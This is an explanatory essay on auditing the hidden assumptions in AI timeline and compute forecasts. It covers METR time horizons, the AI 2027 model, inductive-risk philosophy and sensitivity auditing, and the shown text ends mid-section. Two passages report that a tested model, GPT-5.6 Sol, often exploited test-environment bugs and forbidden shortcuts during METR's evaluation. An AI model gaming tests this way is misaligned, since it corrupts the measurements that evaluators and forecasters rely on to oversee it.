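# Auditing the assumptions in forecasts of AI timelines and computing power

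## What do AI forecasts claim, and where do assumptions enter?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. It is usually a probability distribution over dates. Headlines give one date from it, most often the median, which is the date by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened. Other forecasts concern compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. Many timelines begin with a forecast of compute.

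AI forecasting is about as old as the field. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) traces it to a poll of people who attended the Dartmouth conference in the 1950s. The paper also describes how Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, in the first edition of their AI textbook, extended a plot of the best chess programs' ratings since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the best human player in 1997. Chess already had a rating scale that covered both people and programs, an advantage most AI forecasters lack. No such scale existed for "high-level machine intelligence", the usual target of the forecasts the paper reviewed, so anyone who forecasts it first has to decide what to measure and then make many other choices.

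### Four kinds of forecast

Expert surveys and panels collect people's judgements. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), for instance, a standing panel of AI experts and of generalists with strong forecasting records gave probabilities for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that matches or beats people at most mental work.

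Trend extrapolation fits a curve to past measurements and extends it. Many current timelines extrapolate the time horizon, a measure from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an AI system would complete with a given probability. A system with an 80% time horizon of three hours should succeed four times in five on tasks that take a skilled person three hours. The three hours describe the difficulty of the task, and the system itself may need only minutes. The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double.

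Other models forecast AI ability from compute. They measure compute in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations, and a system's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. (FLOPS with a capital S commonly means operations per second. The two are easy to confuse, and a footnote in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), uses the speed where it means the total.) The best-known model of this kind is Biological Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra built in 2020. It uses estimates of the human brain's computing capacity as an anchor, projects when developers will have a matching amount of compute, and put the median around 2050. Such models must also account for algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed level of performance. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain from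 algorithmic progress since a base year.

A scenario describes one way events could unfold, and some scenarios are supported by simulations. The best-known is AI 2027, published in April 2025. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) estimates its timeline with a program that draws a value for each uncertain quantity, computes an arrival date, and repeats this thousands of times. The forecast is the distribution of these dates.

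These kinds of forecast draw on one another. The successor to the AI 2027 model converts effective compute into ability, but it uses METR's time horizons to set how much effective compute the target requires (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). A flaw in METR's measurements would therefore also affect this forecast, which looks from outside like separate evidence.

### Five places where assumptions enter

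An embedded assumption is a choice built into a forecast that affects its result but that a reader cannot see from the headline. Few forecasters list their assumptions clearly, and people who build AI systems seem no better at it. In *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 machine-learning practitioners and found that they recorded their assumptions only vaguely. The paper treats an assumption as part of an argument, so a reader can look for a forecast's assumptions by working out what else must be true for the predicted date to follow from the data. In AI forecasts, these assumptions appear in five places.

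Forecasters first have to define what they are forecasting, and their definitions differ. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does. The company must be able to run 30 copies for each of its human research engineers on 5% of its compute, with each copy finishing tasks 30 times faster than that best engineer. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about something much broader, a commercially available system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The two systems are unlikely to arrive at the same time. Sarma and colleagues also distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed, and when it measurably affects society. A computer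 scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 can therefore both be right. The same group can also change its target between forecasts. The AI 2027 forecasters have since replaced the superhuman coder with an "automated coder", a system so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

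Forecasts also depend on the choice of data. In January 2026 METR enlarged its task collection from 170 to 228 tasks and re-measured 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a doubling time since 2023 of 131 days with the new collection and 165 days with the old, over largely the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. Even with the tasks fixed, evaluators have to decide which successes to count. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often exploited bugs in the test environment or used forbidden shortcuts, and its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored those runs.

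A larger choice is whether to use benchmark tasks at all. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam prefers records of real work inside AI companies. He finds 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He had adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and faulty tools. Company records have selection problems too, since staff decide which jobs to give an AI, but the gap between these minutes and the hours found on benchmarks is too large to ignore.

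The shape of the growth curve is a structural assumption, separate from the values of the model's parameters. A constant doubling time gives exponential growth. If each doubling takes less time than the one before, growth is superexponential, and long horizons arrive much sooner. Lifland gave exponential and superexponential growth 45% each and a slowing trend 10%; Jurkovic gave them 50%, 40% and 10%, respectively. METR reports that an exponential fits the measurements up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That fit is weak evidence about horizons of months or years, where no measurements exist.

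Forecasters also choose parameter values for the shape they have picked. Jurkovic and Lifland both used a median doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9 months. They also used the same definition of a superhuman coder, word for word, but disagreed about what time horizon would satisfy it. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 working months. Lifland's was ten working years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years.

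Assumptions enter last in how forecasters combine and present results. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes three dates that readers often confuse: the median of all the simulated dates, the date the model gives when every parameter is set to its median, and an "all-things-considered" forecast, which adjusts the model's output for what the model leaves out. In April 2025, Lifland's two models had medians of 2027 and 2028, and his all-things-considered median was 2030. According to a reply under *Comments on AI 2027*, the 2027 in the scenario's name was roughly each forecaster's modal year, the single most likely one. In a distribution with a long tail of late dates, the mode falls well before the median.

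The Forecasting Research Institute's survey shows how a forecast's condition can be overlooked. Its median expert expected AGI in 2050, on the condition that most of the panel comes to agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median probability of that condition was 80%. If we treat the panel's medians as one person's beliefs and include the 20% chance that the condition isn't met, AGI has an even chance of arriving by the date when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%). That date is between 2050 and 2065, the year for which the experts' conditional probability was 75%.

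### An audit and a rival forecast

One response to a doubtful forecast is to make another, as FutureSearch, a group of professional forecasters, did for the arrival of the superhuman coder. *Superhuman Coding in AI 2027* gives FutureSearch's medians as January 2032 from the model and November 2033 all things considered, compared with Lifland's 2030. The comparison is informative, but readers cannot tell from the gap alone which of the five kinds of choice produced it, or whether several large disagreements cancelled out.

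An auditor searches an existing forecast for embedded assumptions, changes them one at a time, and records how far the date moves. This requires no opinion about when superhuman coders will arrive, and the forecast may hold up. Some questionable assumptions matter little. In one part of their model, Lifland and Jurkovic had to guess the highest achievable score on a benchmark. They report that shifting the guess by 0.25, one standard deviation of their uncertainty, moved the date on which AI systems would max out the benchmark by about half a year. That shift is small compared with their final interval, which runs from 2026 to past 2050.

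### One formula, four dates

The simplest extrapolation of a time horizon fits on one line, and it is enough to show the method. If the doubling time stays constant,

time to target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon / starting horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings needed to get from the starting horizon to the target. The starting horizon here is 3.1 hours, the 80% value that METR published on 8 May 2026 for an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. The targets are the two medians from AI 2027, 1.5 working months and ten working years. Lifland and Jurkovic count 2,000 working hours to the year, so these are 250 and 20,000 hours. METR gives a doubling time of 89 days for models since 2024 and 197 days for the whole series since 2019.

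| Horizon required | Doublings to go | Doubling every 89 days | Doubling every 197 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 hours | 6.3 | 1.5 years (late 2027) | 3.4 years (autumn 2029) |
| 20,000 hours | 12.7 | 3.1 years (mid-2029) | 6.8 years (early 2033) |

All four dates come from the same formula and starting value, yet they span more than five years. Forecasters can also reach nearly the same date from very different assumptions. One who sets a low bar and expects slow progress gets autumn 2029, and one who sets a very high bar and expects fast progress gets the middle of that year.

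The two choices also interact, because the effect of a higher target depends on the assumed pace of doubling. Raising the target from 250 to 20,000 hours always adds 6.3 doublings, which take a year and a half at the faster pace and nearly three and a half years at the slower one. Lifland judged that a superhuman coder needs a horizon of about six working months on real work, timed against the best humans with strong incentives. He then raised this to ten years on METR's tasks, timed the way METR times them, which accounts for 4.3 of the 6.3 doublings.

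By comparison, a modest error in the starting value changes the forecast dates little. The best 80% horizon on METR's chart rose from 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026 to 3.1 hours less than three weeks later, after a single model was added. Using the older figure would delay every date by one doubling, about three months at the fast pace and six and a half at the slow one. Starting from Naam's 16 minutes instead would add 3.5 doublings, or between 0.9 and 1.9 years, without accounting for his further claim that horizons on real work also grow more slowly. Changing the shape of the curve can bring dates forward by just as much. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, as in the superexponential option of the AI 2027 model, the longest wait in the table falls from 6.8 years to about 4.0.

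This example is not a forecast. METR fitted both doubling times to 50% horizons, but the example applies them to an 80% horizon. METR finds the two trends very similar, so the substitution is acceptable, but only for an illustration. Both targets are also far above 16 hours, and METR calls its measurements above that level unreliable with this set of tasks. The formula also omits the speed and cost requirements in the definition of a superhuman coder.

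*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. That is about 110 days, between the two rates in the table. This second-hand account gives no success rate for the week-long tasks, so their length cannot replace the 80% starting value.

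### Who uses the forecasts

Government officials use AI timelines to set policy, investors to allocate capital, laboratory leaders to plan research, and funders to decide what to support. Cotra built Biological Anchors for one such funder, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). Anyone who relies on a forecast's dates also relies on its assumptions. Sarma and colleagues cite a series of 2024 wargames in which participants had to recommend policy for a world with AGI. The recommendations varied dramatically with how participants defined AGI and how much time they believed they had left.

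## When does an assumption in a forecast rest on values?

An assumption in a forecast is value-laden if honest people with the same evidence could settle it differently because they weigh outcomes or errors differently. Hardly anyone disputes that values affect how people act on a finished forecast. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who may weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently. Philosophers of science have argued since the middle of the last century about whether values also enter the work that produces the result. If they do, a reader who adopts a forecaster's date may also adopt some of the forecaster's priorities without noticing.

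### Accepting a claim or reporting a probability

Evidence never proves a scientific hypothesis completely. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that anyone who accepts a hypothesis must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, we would want to be surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had needed to be that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in that form. Philosophers now use the term "inductive risk" for the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim.

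Rudner argued that science involves value judgments because scientists accept and reject hypotheses. This is harder to dismiss than the usual arguments, which he thought were weak, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of the scientific method itself. One of the usual arguments is that scientists choose their problems according to what they care about, but a defender of value-free science can reply that this choice comes before the science. Another is that scientists have biases, but they can try to keep these out of their results.

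Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, argued instead that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses and not accept or reject them at all. Suppose that tests on a sample make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The probability might be high enough for a vet to inoculate a pet monkey but too low for a doctor to inoculate a child, and the scientist can't tell from the hypothesis who will get the vaccine. If she accepts or rejects the hypothesis once for everybody, she will serve either the doctor or the vet badly. Using the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone with less at stake. If she reports the probability, the doctor and the vet can each weigh the consequences of being wrong. A timeline forecaster who publishes a full probability distribution is following this advice.

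Rudner had anticipated this reply. He said that a scientist who reports that a hypothesis has probability p is accepting another hypothesis, that its probability is p. Jeffrey answered that the scientist need not accept that one either. He admitted that his own view had serious difficulties, perhaps fatal ones, including the lack of a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines the probabilities of hypotheses. Rudner's point has a practical version in forecasting. A forecaster who reports 45% has decided to stop looking for reasons to say 40% or 50%, and how long it is worth looking depends on how much harm the error would do.

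### Choices that come before the probability

A more damaging objection to Jeffrey is that scientists make many uncertain choices long before they have a probability to report. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, showed this with studies of dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. In 1978 toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a rat study that regulators later relied on to set limits. Pathologists have examined the liver slides from its female rats at least three times and reached different tumour counts. For the 1990 count, seven pathologists could not agree on how to classify the abnormalities and decided by majority vote. Maine then relaxed its dioxin regulation.

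A pathologist who treats every borderline slide as non-cancerous will miss some cancers and make dioxins look safer than they are, which harms public health. Treating every borderline slide as malignant will make dioxins look more dangerous than they are, which imposes needless costs on industry. A regulator who receives only the finished risk estimate cannot weigh these errors, because she doesn't know which slides were borderline or how the pathologists classified them. Jeffrey's division of labour fails here, and Douglas concludes that the scientists have to consider the consequences themselves.

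She finds the same problem in the choice of a statistical test. In any given experiment, a stricter standard for calling an effect real produces fewer false alarms but more missed effects. A larger experiment reduces both, but a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million. The Dow study used 50 rats at each dose, too few to detect one extra case of cancer per hundred rats. Finding no effect at the lowest dose could therefore mean that there is a safe threshold, or that the dose does a small amount of harm that the study missed.

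METR had to decide how to score GPT-5.6 Sol runs that involved exploited bugs and forbidden shortcuts. An evaluator who mainly fears missing a dangerous ability has a reason to count doubtful runs as successes, while one who mainly fears a false alarm has a reason to exclude them. If such runs are more common among newer models, a lenient rule lengthens the latest time horizons but not the older ones, which steepens the trend. Any forecast that extrapolates the published horizons then depends on that scoring rule.

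### Climate models and hedged claims

The philosopher Eric Winsberg has extended the argument to climate models, where the output is often a probability and Jeffrey's advice might seem to work best. The many people who contribute to such a model repeatedly decide which predictions to prioritize and which errors to tolerate, and nobody can trace how these decisions combine to affect a particular result. Winsberg concludes that the probabilities scientists derive from the models reflect past priorities. Parker, in *Values and uncertainties in climate prediction, revisited*, raises two objections and argues that Winsberg exaggerates the influence of social values on these estimates. She does not think either objection wholly defeats his conclusion.

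Betz (2013), in *In defence of the value free ideal*, rejects the premise, which he finds behind the whole debate, that scientists must give policymakers plain claims such as "there is a safe dose of dioxin". They can instead weaken a claim until the evidence supports it beyond reasonable doubt. In the dioxin case, they could report a range of tumour counts, run the analysis with and without a safe threshold, or make the result conditional on a stated assumption. Betz also doubts that every choice the evidence leaves open must rest on values. A scientist could make such a choice by rolling a die, and it is hard to say which values she would then be endorsing.

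He cites the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, as his example of good practice. As he reads its guidance, experts who cannot agree on probabilities should give a range without probabilities, and experts who cannot agree on a range should give an order of magnitude.

Several philosophers think this only moves the value judgement elsewhere. In a passage Betz quotes from her 2009 book, Douglas points out that an estimate of uncertainty can itself be wrong, and that deciding the remaining error is unimportant is a moral judgement. Betz considers such doubts unreasonable once a claim is weak enough. One reply to him, *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, argues that the panel still has to "translate" claims. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, also looks at the form in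 which advisers have to communicate, and concludes that for practical reasons they cannot avoid value judgements.

Weakening a claim makes it less useful. Few forecasters would dispute that AGI will probably arrive between next year and 2200, but that range is too wide to plan with. A narrower range is more useful but more likely to be wrong, and how far a forecaster should narrow it depends on what users need and how much errors would harm them.

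Much of AI forecasting supports Betz's view. Timeline models are far smaller than climate models, so Winsberg's argument has less force against them. A forecaster who is unsure of a doubling time can try several in the model and publish all the resulting dates without making a value judgement.

The data support Douglas's view. Forecasters who extrapolate time horizons can vary METR's choices of tasks, timing and scoring only if METR publishes enough detail. METR's warning about the scoring of GPT-5.6 Sol is the kind of disclosure that Betz recommends. However, his remedy works only for choices that somebody has recognised as choices, and only for a few at a time. Twenty yes-or-no choices have more than a million combinations, so somebody has to decide which ones are important enough to report.

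### The cost of a single date

Rudner's argument applies most directly when a forecaster has to give one date, as in a headline or a scenario title, and cannot use a distribution to express as much uncertainty as the evidence requires.

Let T be the date when AI reaches the stated level and r the date the forecaster reports. If AI arrives before r, the warning was too late, and each year of the gap costs a. If AI arrives after r, people prepared too early, and each year costs b. The expected cost is

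C(r) = a × E[max(r − T, 0)] + b × E[max(T − r, 0)]

Here E means the average over the forecaster's probability distribution. Now suppose that she moves r slightly later. Let F(r) be the probability that AI has arrived by r. With that probability, the move makes a late warning even later, at a cost of a per year. With probability 1 − F(r), AI has not arrived yet, and the move saves b per year. The cost is lowest where the two effects balance:

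a × F(r) = b × (1 − F(r)), which gives F(r) = b / (a + b)

The best date to report is therefore the b/(a + b) quantile of the distribution, the date by which AI has that probability of arriving. If both errors are equally bad, this is the median. If being a year too late is three times as bad as being a year too early, it is the 25th percentile. Under these assumptions, the median is best only for someone who minds both errors equally, so it is not a neutral choice.

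In this worked example, the waiting time from October 2026 follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows the normal bell curve. The median wait is ten years, and the standard deviation of its natural logarithm is 1. These numbers are invented, but the early peak and long tail of late dates are typical of published timelines.

| Cost of a year too late : a year too early | Best quantile | Waiting time | Date to report |
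|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 3 | 75th percentile | 19.6 years | 2046 |
| 1 : 1 | median | 10.0 years | 2036 |
| 3 : 1 | 25th percentile | 5.1 years | late 2031 |
| 9 : 1 | 10th percentile | 2.8 years | mid-2029 |

The dates span almost 17 years, although everyone in the table has the same beliefs about AI. Planning around the median instead of the 25th percentile raises the expected cost by about 20% for a user with costs of 3 to 1, while planning around the 25th percentile instead of the median raises it by about 10% for a user with equal costs. This is Jeffrey's problem of the child and the monkey, and his solution works here too. The forecaster can publish F, and each user can supply their own a and b.

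The formula assumes that harm grows in proportion to the size of the error, which may not be true. If a safety measure takes five years to put in place, a warning four years ahead may be worth little more than no warning. If the harm grows with the square of the error, equally in both directions, the best date to name is the mean of the distribution, which in this example is 16.5 years away. The harm from naming a date too early is also easy to underestimate, because when that year passes without incident, many people will stop listening to whoever named it and to others who give similar warnings.

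### Would different stakes change the choice?

An assumption rests on values if two honest people with the same evidence but different things at stake would choose differently.

People who agreed on all the evidence would clearly still choose different definitions of AGI. In the expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires companies to deploy the machines. A labour minister has reason to ask about the second, while a security official may need to know about the first or about something narrower still, and evidence cannot show that either is asking the wrong question.

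This does not make the definition a flaw. Douglas accepts that people may choose what to study because of what they value. The harm comes when forecasts of different targets share a label that hides this choice, and readers apply the date for one target to another. Blili-Hamelin and co-authors, who criticise AGI as a research goal, object that talk of AGI treats a contested choice about what is worth building as if it were neutral.

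Even people who care about the same outcome may define it differently. Someone settling a bet may want a target that is fairly easy to check, such as "AI can replace 99% of current fully remote jobs". But the forecast date for that target could depend on a few jobs that law or custom reserves for humans, and these hardly matter to someone who wants to know how long there is to make AI safe. That person may prefer a vaguer target, such as AI that could take over if it were misaligned. The choice between a 50% and an 80% time horizon is similar, because it depends on how bad it is for a task to fail. So is the choice of a discount rate in an economic model.

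The decision to publish a scenario set earlier than one's median is also value-laden, even if it was made for other reasons. According to a co-author, 2027 was the median of the project's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team began writing AI 2027. He later moved his median to 2028, but changing the nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. The other authors had later medians but found 2027 plausible. In that account, the choice of year had more to do with convenience and a preference for telling one person's story than with any calculation of how much harm an error would do.

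Still, the quantile formula shows for whom a modal date such as 2027 would be a suitable warning. In the lognormal example, the mode is 3.7 years away, and the chance that AI arrives by then is only 16%. Reporting the mode would be best for someone for whom each year of error is about five times as bad when the forecast is too late as when it is too early. Kokotajlo's more recent distribution, for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, peaks in 2028 and has a median of 2030. He gives a 27% chance of arrival by 2028, so the same calculation gives a ratio of about 2.7.

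Someone who mainly fears that governments will be unprepared could reasonably publish the early scenario, while someone more worried that a missed date will discredit later warnings could set the same story in 2030. Neither choice changes the probabilities, as long as readers can find them and don't mistake the year in the title for the median.

### Planning for short timelines

Some people who work on AI safety argue that they should plan mainly for short timelines, even if longer ones are more likely, because their work does more good if AI arrives soon. Fewer people will have worked on the risks by then, so each additional person matters more. It is easier to plan for a world with much the same companies, technologies and politicians as today's. Many also think a fast transition would be more dangerous, so there would be more harm to prevent.

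The argument can be written as a formula. Let p be the probability of a short timeline, and suppose that an hour of work does k times as much good there as in a long one. Short timelines then account for this share of the expected good from the hour:

p × k / (p × k + 1 − p)

If p is 25% and k is 3, the share is exactly half, so someone who thinks short timelines have only a one-in-four chance could reasonably give them as much weight as all other timelines combined.

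The main dispute is about k, which differs between kinds of work. Founding a research field or training students takes years to produce results, and the benefits can compound if there is time, so k may be well below 1 for such work. With p at 25% and k at one third, short timelines account for only 10% of the expected good. Slow projects can still be worthwhile despite a substantial chance of being too late. For example, a book that needs five years to have an effect loses about a fifth of its expected value if there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first. Work on short timelines may also be less neglected than its supporters think, if most people in the field already favour it. Supporters reply that work aimed at short timelines usually remains useful if AI comes later, while work aimed at long timelines does not carry over as well if AI comes sooner.

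These are mostly questions of fact, but k also depends on what counts as good. Someone who mainly wants to prevent a catastrophe in the next few years may set k higher than someone who cares more about how good the world becomes after the transition.

Either way, k belongs in the plan, not in the forecast. Suppose a forecaster raises the probability of a short timeline from 25% to 50% because short timelines matter more. A funder who reads 50% and also thinks k is 3 will give short timelines a 75% share. The funder has counted the same consideration twice and cannot correct for it without knowing what the forecaster did. The same double counting happens when a forecaster passes off a 25th percentile as a median and a cautious reader then plans for an even earlier date.

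### Values, uncertainty and motivated reasoning

People can disagree about an uncertain number without disagreeing about values. Lifland and Jurkovic gave very different estimates of the time horizon that a superhuman coder needs, yet they were working on the same forecast, and nothing suggests that they weighed errors differently. Better evidence on how benchmark tasks compare with real work might bring their estimates together, but giving them identical stakes probably would not. Values can influence the result of such uncertainty if somebody has to settle on one number, but the uncertainty alone does not make the number value-laden.

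Douglas distinguishes motivated reasoning from legitimate value judgements. Values can play an indirect role by helping to decide how much evidence to require, given how bad an error would be. They play a direct role when they take the place of evidence, and in judging data she rejects this as seeing something because one wants to see it. An official who thinks 2036 is more likely but prepares for 2031, because being late would be worse, is making a value judgement. If she comes to believe in 2031 because that date would help her get a budget, she is engaging in motivated reasoning. A minister who hears that experts disagree and adopts whichever date requires the least work is doing the same.

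Financial interests can produce this kind of reasoning, but so can a reputation for scepticism or a wish to raise the alarm. It is hard to detect from the forecast alone. A long series of assumptions that all make the date earlier may be a sign of it, but a forecaster who openly treats warning too late as worse than warning too early could make the same assumptions.

An auditor can ask the forecaster what date she would give to someone for whom the opposite error would be worse. If she shaded the date deliberately, she can answer, because she has kept her beliefs separate from her concern about which error is worse. If she has talked herself into the date, she will have no other date to give. The question can reveal self-deception, but it will not catch someone who is lying. Asking it fits Rudner's view that scientists cannot avoid making value judgements, so objectivity requires them to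 be precise about the ones they make.

For decisions about data, evaluators can also hide the information that would let them favour a result, for example by scoring runs without knowing which model produced them. This method had limits in the dioxin study because the two higher doses had visibly damaged the rats' livers, so the pathologists could recognise those slides, which included most of the borderline cases. Similarly, hiding a new model's name doesn't blind a scorer who can recognise the model from the way it works.

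## How is a forecast audited, step by step?

An auditor does the cheap checks first, because later steps depend on earlier ones. Varying a model's parameters is wasted effort if the program has a bug. A full audit has eight steps:

1. List the assumptions and trace each number to its source.
2. Rerun the code and compare it with the written description.
3. Feed in extreme inputs.
4. Backcast: run the model on the past and see whether it reproduces what happened.
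5. Vary the parameters.
6. Replace the structural assumptions.
7. Score the model's predictions on data that the forecaster did not use to build it.
8. Ask who framed the question and whom the answer affects.

Sarma and colleagues want influential AI forecasting models to get the same kind of scrutiny as climate and macroeconomic models, and their list includes several of these steps. Most of the methods come from other fields, where people have audited models for decades.

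### Sensitivity auditing

Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's inputs to see how much each one changes the output. Saltelli, Guimarães Pereira and colleagues (2012), in *What do I make of your Latinorum?*, argued that this is too narrow when a model informs policy. They think some modellers use mathematics to confuse people, as a priest uses Latin in the novel their title comes from. They proposed "sensitivity auditing", which covers the whole modelling process. *Should statistics rescue mathematical modelling?* (2017) includes the modellers' motives, power relations and norms in the scope of the audit.

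The method has seven rules. Lo Piano, Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity auditing*, give the current version, which in paraphrase runs as follows:

- Check whether the mathematics is there to persuade.
- Hunt for assumptions.
- Look for uncertainty that the modeller has played down or exaggerated.
- Find the sensitive assumptions before a critic does.
- Be transparent.
- Ask whether the model answers the right question, as well as whether the sums are correct.
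- Carry out thorough uncertainty and sensitivity analyses.

The rule about uncertainty applies to both understating and overstating it. A modeller may understate the uncertainty in the inputs because nobody wants a cost–benefit analysis whose results range from a large loss to a large gain. Someone who wants to block a regulation may exaggerate the uncertainty.

Lo Piano and colleagues report an audit of a scenario in which a narrator in 2050 looks back on how the world came to feed itself sustainably. The scenario assumed that crop yields would grow steadily for decades, although soils erode and returns diminish. It gave the reduction in farmland to three significant digits, as 438 million hectares, although estimates of the area farmed today are uncertain by about 20%. Its creators had not tested how far the result depended on their assumptions, and they supplied the model only on request.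 The assumptions about yields, diets and land all seemed too optimistic. An AI timeline with a constant doubling time also assumes steady growth, though it is much less clear that returns will diminish for AI progress than for soil.

### Listing assumptions and grading numbers

The auditor usually has to reconstruct the list of assumptions herself. Mothilal and colleagues point out that the conclusion of one argument can be a premise of the next, so she traces each number back until she reaches a measurement or a guess. She also has to look for what the modeller left out, which in a timeline forecast might be a war, a chip shortage or a law that halts training.

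A Dutch case shows why an auditor should also check the assumptions behind a model's inputs. Saltelli and colleagues describe how a ministry asked the national public health institute how many cases of childhood leukaemia overhead power lines would cause, if they caused any. The institute calculated 0.4 to 0.5 extra cases a year, in a country with 110 cases a year. Later auditors found 35 assumptions in the calculation, some of them unstated, and held a workshop where experts, including some from the institute, ranked them by influence. The most influential assumptions had the weakest support. The most problematic ones were hidden in the risk figures the institute had taken from epidemiologists.

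To judge support, those auditors used NUSAP, a system for grading the quality of numbers that Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz introduced in 1990. The name stands for five things to record about a number:

- Numeral: the value itself.
- Unit: what it counts.
- Spread: its statistical or measurement error.
- Assessment: an expert judgement of its reliability.
- Pedigree: a grade for how people produced it.

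Experts score pedigree from 0 to 4 on several criteria. Under "empirical basis", for example, a large sample of direct measurements scores 4, an educated guess scores 1 and crude speculation scores 0. Another criterion, "proxy", is how closely what is measured matches what is of interest. Under guidance from PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, experts give a lower score for validation when the comparison is indirect or incomplete.

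*Uncertainty management in complex models* (van der Sluijs, Risbey and colleagues, 2002) applied NUSAP to TIMER, an energy model that helped produce emission scenarios for the IPCC. The researchers varied its 300 inputs between half and one and a half times their usual values and found that about a third mattered. Nineteen experts then met for two days to grade 39 parameters, chosen mainly for their influence. When the researchers plotted influence against pedigree, three inputs fell close to what they called the danger zone, where influence is high and support is weak. These were structural change in the economy, population, and the rate at which energy efficiency improves by itself.

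The grades were less precise than they look on the plot. Most averages fell in a narrow band, and experts who had discussed a parameter in the same group agreed more with one another than with the other groups. The plot still helps an auditor decide which parameters to check first, namely those that strongly affect the result and lack good evidence.

### Rerunning, extreme inputs and backcasts

Next, the auditor tries to reproduce the published result from the forecaster's own code and data. If she gets a different date, the forecaster may have changed the program after writing up the result. If she gets the same date, she compares the program with the written description line by line, looking for bugs, undocumented parameters and steps that the text describes differently. If the forecast uses a simulation, she also reruns it with different random numbers. If the median moves by several months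 between runs, the forecaster drew too few samples.

All these steps require access to the underlying data. Lo Piano and colleagues criticise the international PISA school tests because outsiders cannot get the data needed to check how modelling choices affect countries' scores. Even with access, according to Saltelli and colleagues, hardly anyone reproduces a model unless it is already controversial, because nobody pays for the work.

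A program can match its description and still give absurd results, so the auditor also tries extreme inputs. The one-line extrapolation of time horizons correctly gives a waiting time of zero when the target equals the starting horizon. In the superexponential version, each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, so the waiting times form a geometric series, and infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. If the first doubling takes 89 days, AI reaches every target within 890 days, including tasks that would take a person a million years. The curve might still describe the next few doublings well, but a forecaster who uses it has to say where it stops applying.

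Backcasting checks a forecasting model against the past. The auditor can start the model at an earlier date, with the data available then, or run it backwards from today. Running the simple extrapolation backwards from an 80% time horizon of 3.1 hours in May 2026, with a doubling time of 89 days, gives a horizon of about one second in early 2023. Chatbots could already write short working programs by then, so the fast pace cannot have held for long before 2024, when METR's estimate of it begins. A forecaster who extends that pace for years has to explain why it will continue for longer than it already has.

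Saltelli and colleagues give an example of a parameter fitted to a short and favourable period. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks priced bundles of mortgages with a formula that needed the correlation between defaults. Analysts estimated this correlation from a few years of rising house prices, so joint defaults looked very unlikely. A backcast to an earlier housing slump might have exposed the problem. Passing a backcast is weaker evidence than failing one, because a model tuned to past data will reproduce that data even if the model is wrong.

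### Varying the parameters

Lo Piano and colleagues distinguish uncertainty analysis from sensitivity analysis. In an uncertainty analysis, the modeller gives each uncertain input a range and a distribution, runs the model many times, and gets a distribution of results. A sensitivity analysis then shows which inputs cause most of the spread in those results.

The easiest way to do the second is to change one input at a time and leave the rest at their central values. Most published sensitivity analyses do this. Saltelli and colleagues object to the method, comparing it to testing a scaffold by shaking one ladder at a time. It misses interactions, such as the way a higher target adds more time when doubling is slow. It also leaves most combinations untried. With ten inputs, every point it tests lies inside a ball that fills only 0.25% of the space of possible combinations.

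Variance-based sensitivity analysis varies everything together and then divides up the variance of the result. Let Y be the model's output and X one of its inputs. The first-order Sobol index of X, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', is

S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

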